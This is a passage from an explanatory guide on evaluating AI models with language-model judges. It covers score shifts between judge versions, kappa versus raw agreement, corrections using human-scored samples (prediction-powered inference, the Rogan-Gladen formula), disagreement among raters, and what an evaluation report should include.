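|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
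| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its results drop by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well in both. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one step and more severe in the next, so a newer version isn't always more severe.

Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same, which would make the change hard to notice. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

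A new version of a judge model can shift the scores or give nearly every item the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight models gave to proposals for machine learning research. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 SD. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific, different explanation for each. It also replaced 59% of the proposals that the old version would have put in the top 30%.

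Zhang and Yang say an evaluator can recalibrate if all scores move together, but has to rescore the old answers if their order changes, because the old scores then can't be converted into new ones. They recommend against using the new judge for a task if it gives nearly all answers the same score. Mistral's problem was specific to the task, since the new version still distinguished between pieces of code. It was also partly due to the prompt, since rewording the prompt for the proposals made the new version's scores more varied, though still much less so than the old version's.

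The answers used to test a judge should resemble the ones it ordinarily rates. The new Gemma looked 0.30 SD harsher on a set of proposals that included deliberately chosen good and flawed ones, but only 0.11 SD harsher on ordinary proposals, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

A judge may need to be checked against human ratings again even if it hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can start to agree less with people when the answers it rates change, for example because users start asking about different topics.

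Before the company switches to a new version, it should use that version to score last month's 200 answers. It should do so while the old version is still available, because providers withdraw models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the experiment. With one run from each version, the difference between their average scores has a margin of about ±0.12 from run noise.

### Agreement beyond chance

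Some evaluations produce a verdict such as pass or fail, and evaluators often report how often the judge and a person agree. Suppose the company's judge and an expert both check 100 answers:

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, which sounds good. But a judge that passed everything would also agree with the expert on 85. Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

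kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the expert gave their verdicts at random in the same proportions, both would pass an answer 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 78%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.32, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything. The company should also publish the four counts, because they show that the judge passed 10 of the 15 answers the expert failed.

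Norman and colleagues calculated kappa for their 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. On a 100-point scale, each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its percentage agreement.

They attribute the gap between percentage agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts, including a tie, so chance agreement is roughly a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Claude Opus 4.6 got a kappa of 0.49, which corresponds to about 66% agreement on all pairs. The percentages leave out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap seems to come from judges and people disagreeing about ties. RewardBench has no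 ties in its human labels, and there the same judge's 94% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.89, close to the reported 0.88.

### Rankings of judges

The best judge on one benchmark may be a poor choice for another. These are some of the kappas that Norman and colleagues measured, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
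| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 (15) | 0.65 (7) | 0.87 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |

Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Ranks are unstable partly because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's drop to 0.28 on JudgeBench is a real weakness on questions with a correct answer, and it could not be predicted from the MT-Bench result. A judge's rank on general chat questions is therefore weak evidence that it can tell whether the company's tax answers are correct.

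Which judge agrees best with human raters also depends on the measure of agreement. Sunkavalli also used quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements between scores more than small ones. By this measure the two Llama models agreed best with the Brazilian scores, at 0.38, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation. Weighted kappa falls when a judge is too severe, so Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity changed the judges' ranking. Several judges swapped places, but the largest change was 0.029, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could not have detected changes smaller than about 0.11, so it doesn't rule out a small effect.

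### Correcting the 8.6

Suppose the company generates answers to 50 further questions, five on each topic, and both the judge and experts score them. The experts' scores are on average 0.9 points lower than the judge's, and the difference has an SD of 1.2 from answer to answer. The company can use this to correct its average:

corrected average = judge's average on the 200 answers − average gap on the 50 answers = 8.6 − 0.9 = 7.7

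The uncertainty in the 7.7 comes from both the 8.6 and the gap. For new questions on the same topics, the standard error of the 8.6 is 0.07, as before. The standard error of the gap is 1.2/√50 = 0.17. The combined standard error is √(0.07² + 0.17²) = 0.18, which gives a 95% interval of 7.7 ± 0.36.

Without the experts, the company would have published 8.6 ± 0.14. That interval, about 8.5 to 8.7, excludes 7.7 because it accounts only for the choice of questions and run noise. Publishing 7.7 ± 0.14 would also be wrong, because that would treat the 0.9-point correction as exact.

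The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The 50 answers are separate from the 200, so the two errors are independent. If the 50 were part of the 200, the company would need a different formula.
- The answers in each set are independent of one another. Five answers to each of ten questions would count for less than 50 answers to different questions.
- The 50 answers are like the 200. They come from the same assistant and the same mix of topics, and the same version of the judge scored them with the same prompt and number of runs.
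- The experts' scores are the right reference. If one expert scored all 50 answers and is half a point stricter than most, the corrected average will be half a point too low, and the interval won't show it.

The correction also applies only to the overall average. With five answers per topic, the gap for a single topic is uncertain by about ±1.5 points.

This method is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines a small set of human labels with a judge's scores on a much larger set, and according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing number of papers apply it to AI evaluation. A later version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

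corrected average = experts' average on the 50 + λ × (judge's average on the 200 − judge's average on the 50)

If the experts averaged 7.8 on the 50 answers and the judge 8.7, λ = 1 gives 7.8 + (8.6 − 8.7) = 7.7, as before. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the result is the experts' 7.8. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the interval narrowest.

The experts' 50 scores could also have been used without the judge. If those scores have an SD of 1.5, their average has a margin of ±0.42, and adding the judge's 200 scores narrows it only to ±0.36. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using this way if the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and that below 0.2 it is too poor to use. In this example the square is about 0.36. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human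 labels.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, uncorrected judge scores led to false findings of a difference. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

A weak judge may still be useful for some answers. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbots. The researchers trained a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 and people would agree, so that they could use GPT-5.2's verdicts only in those cases.

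If the company compares its assistant with a competitor's, it needs a human-scored sample from each, because the gap between the judge's scores and human scores can depend on who wrote the answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge scored work people had produced with GPT models 0.33 points above the human average, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points above it, though that difference could be chance. The effect was clearer in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), which compared teaching assistants' feedback on programming exercises with feedback from OpenAI's o1. The model rated its own feedback significantly higher than three researchers did.

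### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the company gives its judge a checklist of the facts that each tax answer needs, and the judge finds 60% of them. To correct this figure, the company needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Zhu measured this for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the test with constructed science answers. The judge marked 10.4% of absent statements as present and 0.1% of present ones as absent, so almost all its errors favoured the assistant.

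If the true share is θ, a judge with these error rates finds 0.999θ + 0.104(1 − θ) of the facts. Solving for θ gives

true share = (observed share − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

An observed share of 60% gives a corrected share of (0.60 − 0.104)/(1 − 0.104 − 0.001) = 0.554, or about 55%. The false acceptance rate has a 95% interval from 5.5% to 15.5%, which alone would put the corrected share anywhere between 53% and 58%. The company should measure the rates on its own answers, because Zhu's come from one judge and an artificial task. It also helps to look at errors by checklist item. In Zhu's test, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few items could remove many mistakes.

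Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the observed share and the error rates. They simulated a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it above that. The corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did.

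Unlike subtracting a fixed gap, this formula can still work when the true share changes. With Zhu's error rates, the judge overestimates the share by about 7 points when the true figure is 30%, but by only 1 point when it is 90%. If the company measured the 7-point gap on an early, weak assistant and subtracted it from a strong one's result, it would correct far too much. The formula uses the error rates instead, and Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate as long as those rates don't change. They may change, however, if a better assistant makes mistakes that are harder to catch.

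*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that an evaluator can reuse error rates for several assistants if the judge makes the same mistakes with all of them, while PPI++ needs human labels for each assistant. The formula that corrects for these error rates becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge accepts 45% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones, the formula's denominator is 1 − 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.15, so an error of 3 percentage points in the share of answers the judge accepts becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected share.

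A judge also has to be quite accurate before this correction is better than using the same human effort to rate answers directly. The condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right more than 85% of the time if half the answers are correct, and about 93% of the time if nine in ten are. This assumes that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human comparisons of chatbots was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

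### When people disagree

These corrections treat the human ratings as correct, which is reasonable for answers about the boiling point of water but less so for the tone of a cover letter. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a task with no single right answer. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant in interviews with maths teachers. Trained evaluators rated 60 of these interpretations from 1 to 5, with three people rating each one.

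The reliability of one person's ratings was only 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the quality rated. For the average of three people's ratings, it was 0.74 to 0.78. As with the physicians and legal experts mentioned earlier, the low reliability of a single person's ratings limits how closely any judge can agree with them.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still differed from the people in ways that disagreement among the people doesn't explain. It gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence. It also seemed to judge faithfulness by a different standard. When someone said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model described the speaker as astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.9 on average, but the judge gave it a 2 because the speaker hadn't said so explicitly. People rated another interpretation 2.2, but the judge gave it a 5; it had stayed on topic. Subtracting the average gap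 between the judge's ratings and people's can't fix errors in opposite directions, so the company should read the answers on which they disagree most and decide whether to change the prompt.

Sometimes more than one rating is right. An expert may think an answer deserves either a 7 or an 8 but have to pick one. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), ignoring this can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. The judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. The company could ask its experts to mark every score they would accept, and count the judge as wrong only when its score isn't one of them.

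At least two experts should score some of the same answers, so that the company can see how much their ratings differ. If they differ because one expert overlooked a mistake, the experts can discuss the answer and agree on a gold label. If they differ because one values brevity and the other detail, there is no correct rating, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement. The company can then publish the range of the experts' ratings and say who they were, or it can ask a narrower question that is more likely to have a right answer, such as "Is this tax advice correct?" instead of "How good is this tax advice?"

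### What to report

Using the figures from the invented example, the company could publish a table like this:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model and exact version, settings, dates of scoring, full text of the prompt |
| Counts | 10 topics, 20 questions per topic, one answer per question, one judge, three runs per answer |
| Standard deviations | 0.29 between topic averages, 0.98 between answers' average scores, 0.60 between runs of the same answer |
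| Judge's average | 8.6 ± 0.14 for new questions on these topics |
| Other wordings of the prompt | Averages from 8.3 to 8.7 |
| Damaged answers | 2.5 points lower with a factual error, 0.1 lower with the ending missing |
| Bias tests | 0.3 points for doubling the length with padding, 0.3 for answers from the judge's own family, plus the results for hedging and formatting |
| Human comparison | 50 further answers, five per topic; experts 0.9 lower on average, SD of the difference 1.2; the experts' agreement with each other |
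| Corrected average | 7.7 ± 0.36 |

The company shouldn't subtract the 0.3 for length or the 0.3 for family preference from the corrected average. The experts scored answers of the same length from the same assistant, so the 0.9 already includes both.

A report with room for only one sentence should give the corrected figure: "We estimate that experts would rate our assistant's answers 7.7 out of 10 on average (95% interval 7.3 to 8.1), based on 200 answers scored by a language model and 50 scored by both the model and experts."
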